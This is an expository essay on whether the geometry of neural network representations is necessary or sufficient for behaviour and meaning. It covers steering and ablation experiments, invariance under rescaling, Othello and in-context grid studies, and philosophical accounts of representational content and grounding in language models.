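Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing 16 random features reversed 1%. The 13% figure is less surprising because Tiwari and colleagues chose those features partly for their estimated effect on the output. The 6% figure is more informative because it shows that removing the features that best matched the probe's direction changed the probe's score a lot but the model's answers fairly little. The features the model relies on therefore could not have been identified from the probe's geometry alone.

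### States the network never enters

Interventions can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. This is likely when the representation is curved. If the months lie on a circle, a straight line from January to July passes through the centre, where there is no month. Steering from one to the other can therefore leave the activation at a point that later layers have never processed. Removing the circle's two dimensions moves all twelve months to the centre.

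*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that steered a model towards different emotions. Steering towards joy changed the tone of the text and kept it fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Three raters who did not know which text was which agreed that the tone had shifted as intended, so both directions worked by that measure. A second experiment steered the model through a neutral state on the way to a negative emotion, in case the straight path was the problem. The words became better formed, but the raters did not find the text more coherent.

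The size of the change to the activations also matters. Sofroniew and colleagues used emotion vectors half as long as a typical activation. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that ranked high on both of their lists, they took away only about 6% of the activation's length, and every output was still a valid "True" or "False". That is an easy standard to meet with two permitted answers, but the model's probabilities for the next word also changed little overall. Effects are also hard to compare between models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested, but its measured effect ranged from 17 to over 7,000 at similar strengths. Most of that variation reflected how unevenly each model's activations are spread out, rather than how strongly it represents emotion.

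Patching uses values from real runs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Qwen, a patch along u combines the size of 60 with the other properties of 3, and no prompt would produce that combination. A related problem is that the dimensions Gurnee and colleagues removed could also carry unrelated information. They argue this is unlikely for the character count, because it is active almost everywhere in a text and so leaves little room for anything else.

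The best check is to find an ordinary input that has the effect the mechanism predicts. Gurnee and colleagues did this with what they call visual illusions, sequences of characters that disrupt the model's attention heads and its estimate of where the line ends. Since these sequences are part of the input text, the resulting errors cannot be a side effect of altering the model's activations by hand.

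## Whether the same behaviour can come from a different geometry

Interventions can show that one network uses its helix or its curve of character counts. But such a geometry is not necessary for the task if another network can do the same job without it, and such networks are easy to construct.

### Stretching a layer without changing the output

Rescaling changed the cosine between the word vectors for dog and chair without changing any predictions, and it can also change which points in a hidden layer are neighbours. Suppose a hidden layer represents three inputs as the points P, Q and R, and the next layer computes 3x + 5y from each point's coordinates. We multiply the weights that produce x by 10 and those that produce y by 0.1, then change the next layer to compute 0.3x + 50y.

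| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| R | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) |
| Distance from P to Q | 1 | 10 |
| Distance from P to R | 2 | 0.2 |
| Outputs for P, Q and R | 0, 3, 10 | 0, 3, 10 |

P's nearest neighbour was Q and is now R. The two networks give the same output for every input, because 0.3 × 10x + 50 × 0.1y always equals 3x + 5y. The behaviour therefore can't require Q to be closer to P than R is.

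*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses the general form of this argument. For any invertible linear map M, replacing the hidden vector h with Mh and the next layer's weights W with WM⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WM⁻¹Mh = Wh. M can rotate, stretch or shear the space, so distances, angles and principal components can all change. Parallelograms remain parallelograms, a circle of months becomes an ellipse with the months in the same order, and a refitted linear probe works as well as before.

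Hidden layers can also carry information that the next layer doesn't use, which allows even stranger arrangements of their activations. Braun and colleagues took a network that classified handwritten digits and adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 digits formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave each training image the same label as before, though its scores for each label could change.

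### Where transformers leave room

Transformers allow exact changes of this kind inside their attention heads. A head multiplies the activation at each position by a value matrix, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Applying a linear change to the vectors before averaging gives the same result as applying it to their average, so the output matrix can undo any reversible linear change made by the value matrix. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to rotate the vectors. In many models, the query and key matrices, which determine the weights in the average, allow fewer such changes because the model rotates their outputs by an amount that depends on the position in the text.

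Nonlinear functions also restrict how we can change the geometry without changing the behaviour. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We can still multiply each coordinate by a positive number, and the example with P, Q and R requires only that.

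Most probing studies of language models read the residual stream, the vector that runs through the whole model and to which each layer adds its output. Many models divide this vector by its length before each layer uses it. *ARO* (2026) notes that we can rotate the entire stream in such a model without changing the output, but rotation preserves all distances. Stretching one coordinate would change distances, but it would also change the output. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (0, 5) both have length 5, but if we multiply the first coordinate by 10, their lengths become about 30 and 5. The model then divides the first vector by about six times as much as the second, and no fixed set of weights can correct this for every vector. The distances in the stream are therefore less arbitrary than those inside a head, at least within one trained model.

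At the last layer, behaviour determines part of the geometry. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves a theorem about two models whose output probabilities match for every input. If their final vectors have the same number of coordinates and vary enough, an invertible linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. So if the months formed a circle in one model, they couldn't form a shapeless cloud in the other. But *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that separately trained models almost never match exactly. The theorem also doesn't constrain the earlier layers.

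### The board in Othello models

Experiments on tasks with known rules show what networks tend to learn when nothing forces a particular geometry on them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal next moves from records of Othello games. A nonlinear probe could recover the board from the model's activations, and altering the activations to match a different board changed the predicted moves accordingly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later work as showing that the model first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to choose legal moves.

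*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes read the Othello board much better as "mine" and "yours" than as black and white. Suppose a piece is +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and the turn is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece's colour is then the product of these two numbers, which a linear probe can't compute because it only takes weighted sums. Once we know whose turn it is, both descriptions contain the same information. A network that stored colours could therefore choose the same moves, even though a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" would do badly on it.

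### Grids hidden in a prompt

Language models can also pick up a new structure from a single prompt. *Structured In-Context Task Representations* reports that when a prompt contains sequences generated from a grid or a ring, the model's representations take on that shape. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* repeats the grid experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher places 16 words, such as "apple", "bird" and "opera", on a four-by-four grid and generates the prompt by moving repeatedly from each word to a random neighbour. After about 1,000 words, the model assigns about 90% of its probability to valid next words, and the two leading principal components of its average activations show the grid.

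The model could do this without using a grid, by following the rule that if "bird" has followed "apple" before, it may do so again. Two kinds of attention head can carry out this rule. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the next position, and induction heads use it to find what followed the current word earlier. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy to about 40% but left the grid intact, while switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 30% and broke up the grid. With 32 random heads switched off, accuracy stayed near 85%.

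Copying from the previous position could itself produce the grid. Suppose three words in a row have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the cosine between any two is 0. Adding to each vector the average of its neighbours gives (1, 1, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 1). The first word now has a cosine of 0.87 with the middle one and 0.5 with the last. Doing this once to 16 random vectors reproduced the four-by-four grid, but it doesn't explain why the grid appears in the real model only after so many words.

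A visible grid is therefore not sufficient for accurate predictions. The experiment doesn't show that the grid is unnecessary, because no ablation removed it while leaving accuracy high. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found the same geometry and reported that models often can't use it flexibly. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues give evidence in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that some of the geometry matters for predictions. They mixed walks from two graphs in one prompt, and patching late layers almost completely transferred the model's preference for one graph. They conclude that models both copy earlier transitions and infer structure.

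*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, January 2026) followed up with a harder task. Each of 16 hidden grid positions had four related words, and at each step Gemma 2 was shown only one of the four, chosen at random. The prompt left out some pairs of words from neighbouring positions. The model still favoured these pairs over invalid ones, though less strongly than it favoured pairs that could have appeared. Copying exact pairs can't explain this. But the four words at each position had similar meanings, so the model might have copied what followed a similar word without inferring a grid.

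Hosseini and colleagues measured how straight a path the activations took from word to word. With a simpler grid of 36 words, the path became straighter as the prompt grew, and straightness correlated with the model's preference for valid moves (r = 0.87). The correlation uses averages at five prompt lengths, and any two quantities that rise with length would tend to correlate. Straightness didn't accompany success in every task. When the model learned from examples to name capitals, the path through its correct answers became no straighter, and for riddles it became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues ran no interventions, so the straight path may be another by-product.

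### Symbolic structure in networks that process lists

Distances are easy to change without affecting behaviour, but other patterns survive linear changes. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such a pattern in 120 networks of four designs, which they had trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. In each network, an encoder turns the list into one or more vectors, and a decoder produces the answer from them. McCoy and colleagues approximated the encoder's vectors with the formula

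W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a vector for a letter, rᵢ is a vector for its position, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. In the simplest case, A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The list CA then becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). W and b can stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the formula still fits after the kind of change that gave P a new neighbour.

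They then replaced each encoder with its formula and left the decoder alone. When the formula counted positions from both ends of the list, which gave 21 kinds of position, the decoder's average accuracy was at least 97.3% for every combination of design and task, and over 99% for all but one. A formula that ignored order did badly, except on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need the original order. A formula with 729 kinds of position did worse than the one with 21, so the good fit wasn't just due to flexibility.

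This is strong evidence that ordinary training tends to produce such structure in very different networks. McCoy and colleagues also found it in seven large language models. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the lawyer, the model behaved as if it had been given the altered sentence. But a structure can be common because gradient descent finds it easily, even if other solutions exist.

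### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that produce the same output but have very different internals. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the network's picture shows its behaviour on every input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture of a skull.

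The evolved and trained networks produce pictures of a skull that look identical, but their internal representations differ. In the evolved network, the activations of single neurons, drawn as images, are symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the mouth and eyes. In the trained network, these images are irregular patchworks that become symmetrical only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it splits what should be one concept into disconnected pieces, and "entangled", because it mixes unrelated concepts. Changing one weight in the evolved network could narrow the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network distorted the whole skull.

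Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly when viewed along different axes. They replotted its activations along their principal components and changed its weights in random directions, and still found disorder. However, the comparison favours the evolved network, because visitors kept choosing networks whose random mutations produced good pictures, and such a network would be expected to change gracefully.

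Kumar and colleagues regard the evolved network's representation as closer to understanding than to memorisation. If they are right, geometry could reveal a difference in understanding that no test of the finished picture could detect. They suspect that large language models also have fractured representations, but their evidence for this is weaker. For example, GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese as ten animals. This inconsistency is visible in GPT-3's output, whereas the two skull networks produce the same picture.

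### Computation without visible structure

Even when a network behaves perfectly, its geometry can also be a poor guide to what it computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear. The network got both right on new inputs, but just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the complex one for about 5%.

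For example, suppose the simple feature sets one coordinate to +3.2 or −3.2, and the complex feature sets another to +1 or −1. The network can read both perfectly by checking the signs. But inputs that differ only in the simple feature are 6.4 apart, while those that differ only in the complex feature are 2 apart, so a plot of the main direction of variation shows only the simple feature. This difference in scale also distorts comparisons between networks. The network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the simple feature, and very different from one trained only on the complex feature. Failing to find a pattern for a feature is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't compute it.

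Lampinen and colleagues also give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets people calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the months are numbered from 1 to 12 and each number is hidden by adding a secret random key, starting again at 1 after 12. August (8) with a key of 5 becomes 1, and a delay of six months with a key of 9 becomes 3. Someone who knows neither key can add 1 and 3 to get 4. Subtracting both keys from 4 gives −10, which is 2 on a cycle of twelve, or February.

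If every calculation uses new keys, August is equally likely to appear as any of the twelve numbers, and no circle of months is visible in them. Real homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation made up of additions and multiplications. A system could therefore answer calendar questions without a circle, a linear code or any other pattern that a researcher could see. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, so trained networks are unlikely to work this way, but if visible geometry were necessary, even unlikely systems would need it. Anyone with the keys can still recover the order of the months, so the example doesn't show that a system can do without some systematic relation between its internal states and the months.

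### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also make accurate predictions without learning the rules that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. It accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor. The formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

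Vafa and colleagues developed a general test from this idea. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researcher assigns each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trains the model further on a few examples, and checks whether it gives the same answer for sequences that reach the same board. The Othello models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by board. This doesn't contradict the earlier probe and intervention results. A model may represent the board and use it to choose moves, even if further training builds on the legal moves because they are easier to use.

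The test is behavioural, so a failure doesn't show that Newtonian information is absent from the activations. Not all transformers fail, either. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that in a simplified version of the experiment, the outcome depends on how many past positions the model has access to. It learned a Newtonian model based on forces when it had two, which are enough to work out a velocity, but fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done, when it had many. Both methods can predict an orbit, so we can't tell from accurate predictions alone which one a network has learned.

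### Whether learning needs the structure

A defender of tidy geometry can argue that similarity structure may still be necessary for learning efficiently, since these examples concern only trained networks. But distances can't be necessary for a trained network to generalise well, because the stretched network gives the same output as the original on every input, including inputs from outside the training data. Braun and colleagues prove a similar result for linear networks, and add that coping with noisy inputs doesn't require a geometry that reflects the task.

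How well a network copes with noise in its weights depends on its geometry. In their formula, the extra error grows with the sum of the squared hidden coordinates and the squared weights of the next layer. For P, Q and R this sum is 5 + 34 = 39 before stretching and about 100 + 2,500 = 2,600 afterwards. Common training methods penalise large weights, which favours solutions with a small sum and may help explain why trained networks often have a tidier geometry than the task requires.

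Learning something new also depends on the geometry. Suppose three inputs have hidden vectors A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), and we correct an error on A by one step of gradient descent on the next layer's weights. The weights move in the direction of A, so the output for any other input changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with A, which is 1 for both B and C. If we first multiply the axes by 10 and 0.1, and rescale the next layer's weights so that the network behaves the same, the dot products become 100 for B and 0.01 for C. The correction on A then affects B 10,000 times as much as C. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports more generally that no standard training method treats all such versions of a transformer alike.

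Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turn the reply into a theorem about recognising new combinations of familiar things. Suppose a vision model places pictures at these points:

- red square (0, 0)
- blue square (1, 0)
- red circle (0.8, 0.6)
- blue circle (1.8, 0.6)

The four points form a parallelogram, but the directions for colour and shape aren't at right angles. We train a linear readout for colour on every picture except the red circle. Gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side, here the line x = 0.5, so the readout labels the red circle blue. If the circles were at (0, 1) and (1, 1), the same boundary would label the red circle correctly. Uselis and colleagues prove that for such readouts to succeed with equal confidence whichever suitable examples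 we train them on, the points must form parallelograms in which the directions for different concepts are at right angles.

Existing vision models that came closer to this pattern recognised more unseen combinations. But adding up one vector per concept accounted for only 40 to 60% of the relevant variation, so models can generalise fairly well without meeting the conditions. The theorem assumes linear readouts, a fixed vision model and success with every suitable training set. It therefore shows that the geometry is necessary for one demanding kind of learning, and a system with a different kind of readout might not need it.

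Encouraging regular representations can speed up learning. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and penalised the first when its activations were hard to compress. They tested this on division modulo 97, where transformers typically memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With the usual penalty on large weights, the best version needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems. Without that penalty, the speed-up could exceed a hundredfold. These figures include only the transformer's steps, so they may overstate the saving in computation. The ordinary transformer also eventually learned the task, and its activations became regular as it did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that regularity helps, but doesn't show whether a network could solve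 new problems without it.

A better test would start with several copies of one trained network that give identical outputs. Researchers would scramble the distances between activations in some copies and only rotate the activations in others, then train them all on a new task with few examples. They would tune the step size for each copy, because stretching can slow training for purely numerical reasons. If the scrambled copies needed more examples than the rotated ones, the distances would matter for learning. The evidence would be stronger if the scrambled copies caught up only after researchers restored the original distances. Researchers could also penalise tidy geometry from the start of training. If one network still learned as quickly and generalised as widely, it would refute the claim that such learning needs the geometry. Repeated failures would only make the claim more probable.

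Even repeated failures would be evidence only about networks trained in the usual way. Training consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle someone could run all of it on encrypted numbers. The encrypted network would learn from about as many examples as an ordinary one and generalise about as widely, but its activations would look like noise to anyone without the key.

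## From matching structure to being about the world

Even if a network could do its job without a tidy geometry, the geometry it does have may match something outside it. For example, the similarities among BERT's vectors for colour words partly match how similar the colours look to people. This doesn't establish that BERT represents colours, because two things can match without either being about the other. Two copies of a street map match perfectly, but each is about the city, not the other copy. Matching also works in both directions, so if it were enough for representation, colours would represent BERT's vectors, which nobody thinks they do.

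Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. It pairs internal states with outside things so that the things are related to each other in the same pattern as the states. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what else a language model's states need in order to have content, that is, to be about something.

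### Matches that cost nothing

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that if all we know about some things is that a given structure matches some relation among them, we know almost nothing about them except how many there are. Suppose a model has three internal states, A, B and C, which lie in that order along a line. We can pair them with any three things, such as a teaspoon, the Moon and Oslo respectively, and say that one thing "precedes" another if its partner comes earlier on the line. The teaspoon then precedes the Moon and the Moon precedes Oslo, so the things have the same order as the states, but only because we defined "precedes" to make this happen. The same method works for any number of states and any pattern among them.

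Requiring the relation to be an ordinary one hardly helps when there are so few items. Three things can be ordered in only six ways, so if we can choose among size, age, weight, price and distance from London, we will often find the order we need.

In their study of brain scans, Li, Anders Søgaard and colleagues reply that Newman's objection applies only if the relation is left unspecified. They had specified in advance that they would compare which words are nearest neighbours in the language model and in the scans, and Newman himself had suggested a remedy of this kind. Specifying the relation matters more as the number of items grows. Twelve months can be arranged on a circle in 19,958,400 different orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same order. If a researcher names calendar order beforehand and the months follow it, coincidence is not a serious explanation.

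This answers Newman's objection, but it doesn't establish what the states are about. Li and colleagues matched a model's vectors with measurements of blood flow in the brain, and nobody would conclude that the vectors are about blood flow. They also mention a stronger requirement, which they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: the system has to use the relations.

### One state, several candidates

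Even if a state's match with something isn't due to chance, the state may still match too many things. Landau and Keren explain this disjunction problem with an example based on one from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in poor light. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about "a dog or a horse in poor light", and the person who takes a horse for a dog has made no mistake. The state also covaries with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, so covariation can't explain why it is about the dog instead of either of these.

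The position of BERT's vector for "red" might likewise be about a colour, how that colour looks to people, or how people use the word. These are so closely related that a good match with one usually means a match with the others. Williams points out that the match with colours could be a side effect. If the vectors match word statistics and the word statistics match the colours, the vectors will roughly match the colours too, even if the model uses only the word statistics.

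Whether a vector's position is wrong depends on what the vector is about. If the vector for "red" is about a colour, fixed phrases such as "Red Army" may have distorted its position. The same position may be accurate if the vector is about how people use the word, because people do write about the Red Army. We can't determine which description is right by measuring the position more precisely.

Many philosophers solve the disjunction problem by appealing to function, an approach called teleosemantics. A state is about what it is supposed to track, and its history determines what that is. In the frog's case, natural selection preserved the snap because the small dark things that triggered it were usually flies, which are food. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how this allows for error. If a bee triggers the snap, the frog's state has misrepresented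 the bee, because detecting bees isn't the state's function.

### When a match does some work

Williams builds on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of this approach, in which a structural correspondence gives a system's states content only if the system exploits it. Williams sets two conditions for exploitation. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the target.

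Rats appear to meet both. Their brains contain place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other and tend to be active together, so the connections match the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of how rats plan, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest route before it sets off. If two cells were strongly connected even though a wall separated their places, the rat would then plan a route through the wall.

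Shea uses an example about the colour of neurons to show why sensitivity matters. Suppose that a person's neurons differ slightly in hue, and that redder neurons happen to correspond to taller acquaintances. The hues match the heights, but no process in the brain uses the differences in hue between neurons, so the hues don't represent the heights.

Distances between activations could be like the hues. To compare "violet" with "purple", a researcher usually runs a model on each word separately and calculates the cosine between the two activations. The model never has both activations at once in such an experiment, so it can't compare them. Similar activations often lead to similar outputs, but how much a distance affects the output depends on the weights applied to the activations, as the example of the stretched layer showed.

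Many interventions don't show that a model is sensitive to relations between activations either. Williams observes that changing one activation and watching the output shows only that the model is sensitive to that activation. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing" is stronger evidence, because the same step had a suitable effect from many starting points. Williams speculates that the model might calculate the step from France to Paris and apply it to Poland. If it does, it is sensitive to that kind of step, though perhaps not to distances in general.

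In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attention heads that compare character counts with line widths are a clearer case of sensitivity to a relation. The second condition also holds, because the model would break lines in the wrong places if the counts were wrong. It is therefore reasonable, by Williams's standard, to say that these vectors represent character counts. But the length of a line is a fact about text, which a language model deals with directly, so this case is easier than those of colours, cities and coconuts.

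A model's sensitivity to its own internal structure isn't enough to establish what that structure represents. In another of Williams's examples, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy by chance. The frog's brain may well use those distances, but the asteroids have no effect on whether the frog catches food. To rule out the asteroids as what the brain represents, we have to know what the frog is trying to do. Similarly, we have to know what task a language model is performing to rule out chance matches with its internal structure.

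### If Poland moved its capital

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". Whether it has succeeded depends on whether its task is to predict what people write or to name the actual capital.

| Task | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" after the move |
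|---|---|---|
| Predict what people write | Success | Success |
| Answer truthfully | Success | Failure |

If the model's task is to predict text, it does just as well after a capital moves, even though it now matches the real capitals less closely. This suggests that its success depended on matching word statistics. If its task is to answer truthfully, the worse match explains its failure. Before the move, we could not have told from the model's answers which description of its task was right.

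Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to determine its task. Successful outcomes are the kind that helped to establish or preserve a behaviour, whether through natural selection, survival or learning from feedback. For a language model, the relevant history is its training.

Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that when people name Australia's capital, 60% of them write "Sydney" and 40% write "Canberra". A model that predicts exactly these percentages has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 10% is closer to the truth, but its average penalty is 1.42, so training will push it towards the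 common mistake.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the language model to score well with that network. If people prefer "Canberra" because it is true, the truth of the answer helps explain why the model gives it. Williams concludes that models trained this way can have the task of answering truthfully, whereas the task of a purely pre-trained model is to predict text. BERT is purely pre-trained, so its match with colours can give it content about colours only if that match helps it predict words.

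This makes content depend on something outside the geometry. Two models might arrange the colours identically and yet differ in what the arrangement is about, because people had corrected only one of them for getting colours wrong. Landau and Keren discuss a more extreme case, the philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman", in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact copy of a living person. Shea accepts that the copy's internal states would have no settled content at first, and would acquire it only as the copy learned from its successes and failures. The equivalent for a language model would be random weights that happened to match those of a trained model. The random network would have the same circles and maps and give the same answers, but its states would not yet be about anything. Some people will find this absurd and reject the appeal to history, but those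 who accept that appeal have to conclude that no geometry is sufficient for content.

### Telling the two matches apart

We can know a model's task without knowing how the model carries it out. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. In Williams's example, a pre-trained model continuing a story in the voice of someone who is bad at geography could start from a representation of the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. It would be predicting text, but its success would depend partly on that representation matching the world. Or it could rely entirely on which words tend to go together.

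Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. People often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although the capitals are Canberra and Abuja. Researchers could adjust the activations at one layer to match the real capitals more closely, and in a separate run adjust them to match the common pairings. The adjustment that improves performance more would indicate which match the model exploits. Improvement means better text prediction for a pre-trained model and truer answers for one trained on feedback.

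The choice of layer matters in this experiment. Near the output, moving Australia's representation towards Canberra's will tend to make the answers truer, and moving it towards Sydney's will tend to make them more like what people write, so the result would mostly reflect the standard the researcher had chosen. An earlier layer could be more informative. If changing that layer to match the real capitals more closely made a pre-trained model better at predicting text, including text by people who get the capitals wrong, that would be good evidence that the model uses facts about the world as an intermediate step in its predictions.

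The nearest existing experiment that Williams describes is by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023). They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two pre-trained language models, then moved the activations for city names towards or away from the positions that the probes associated with the true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer made the models slightly better. Chen, Gan and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the models were already close to their best. But we would also expect this pattern if big changes to the activations simply do damage.

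Williams also thinks the researchers should have scored the models on how probable their answers were instead of how true, since the models had learned only to predict text. The researchers tested only for a match with real locations, and Williams thinks a match with word statistics might have mattered more.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the general doubt behind such experiments, which is whether language models could be just as successful without any connection to the things they write about. If a model would do equally well with states that fitted the text but not the world, then on Williams's account its states are not about the world.

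Errors are another kind of evidence. Millière and Buckner describe a test for a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe reads the subject as plural from the activations, then shift the activations towards "singular" and see whether the verb changes. If it does, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject. A similar test could show whether a model names Sydney as Australia's capital because of a wrong entry in its map of capitals or because of a later step. But we can call the entry wrong only if we already have a reason to think the map is about capitals, so the test can't supply that reason.

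### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument that a model trained only on text can't connect its words to the world comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In 2020 they imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one castaway as the other would have. It replies sensibly when the castaway writes about coconuts, but it seems to have no way of knowing that the signal for "coconut" has anything to do with coconuts.

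Bender and Koller expected the octopus's replies to expose it eventually, for example when the castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give plausible answers to questions like this, so Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, consider a version in which the castaways never detect the octopus. The argument then relies on the intuition that the octopus's messages get their meaning entirely from the people who read them, rather than on any failure in the messages.

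In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Replacing the symbols with vectors doesn't obviously solve this problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding" a word. Four of them link the word to another representation, which itself needs explaining: a sensory image, other words, what another speaker has in mind, or a database. Only the fifth, referential grounding, links the word to the thing it refers to. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

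### An answer from structure

Søgaard responds to the octopus thought experiment by arguing that the relations among words contain enough information to work out what the words refer to. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) describes the proposal as a system that matches a language model's word vectors with a vision model's object vectors. An octopus that later saw the islands might similarly look for the pairing of signals and things that best preserved the pattern it had learned from the cable. Researchers have matched groups of pictures to words in much the same way, without any correct pairs to learn from.

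Matching structure can identify what each part of a representation stands for only if the structure is irregular enough. Four points spaced evenly around a circle match the cycle of seasons in eight ways, because we can turn the circle or flip it over. We therefore can't tell from the pattern alone which point stands for winter and which for summer. Patterns among thousands of words are much less regular, so a single pairing may fit best.

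However, being able to find the pairing is different from already having it. Someone who finds an unlabelled street plan may work out that it fits only Lisbon. A crack in a ceiling might fit Lisbon just as well, but it would not be a map of Lisbon. The plan is a map because someone drew it from the city and other people can use it to find their way around. Matching words with a vision model's vectors also leaves part of the problem unsolved, since we still need to know what makes those vectors about objects.

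A language model is more like the plan than the crack in that the world helped to shape it. People write about coconuts partly because they have seen them. Williams doubts that this gives a model's states a useful causal link to coconuts, because we often write about things that are absent, imaginary or in the future. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in a 2026 blog post that people also depend on indirect links. Most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and what others tell us. They accept that models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on such links.

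Another response to the octopus argument does not rely on geometry. According to a theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a name refers to a person or place because a chain of earlier uses leads back to the occasion when someone first gave it. People can use a name successfully even if nearly everything they believe about its bearer is false. Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen apply this theory to language models. If a model counts as part of a linguistic community, its word "Warsaw" could refer to Warsaw in the same way as anyone else's. A common objection is that speakers have to intend to use a name as others do, and it is unclear whether language models have intentions. If the theory does apply, the model's words would refer even if its vectors for cities had no geometric structure, and we would learn nothing about the vectors themselves.

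### An answer from feedback

Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, answers instead that training can give a model more than the octopus had. Suppose the castaway builds the catapult and reports whether it worked, and the octopus keeps whatever habits led to working catapults. The octopus still receives only telegraph signals, but the behaviour of real coconuts now helps determine which internal states it keeps.

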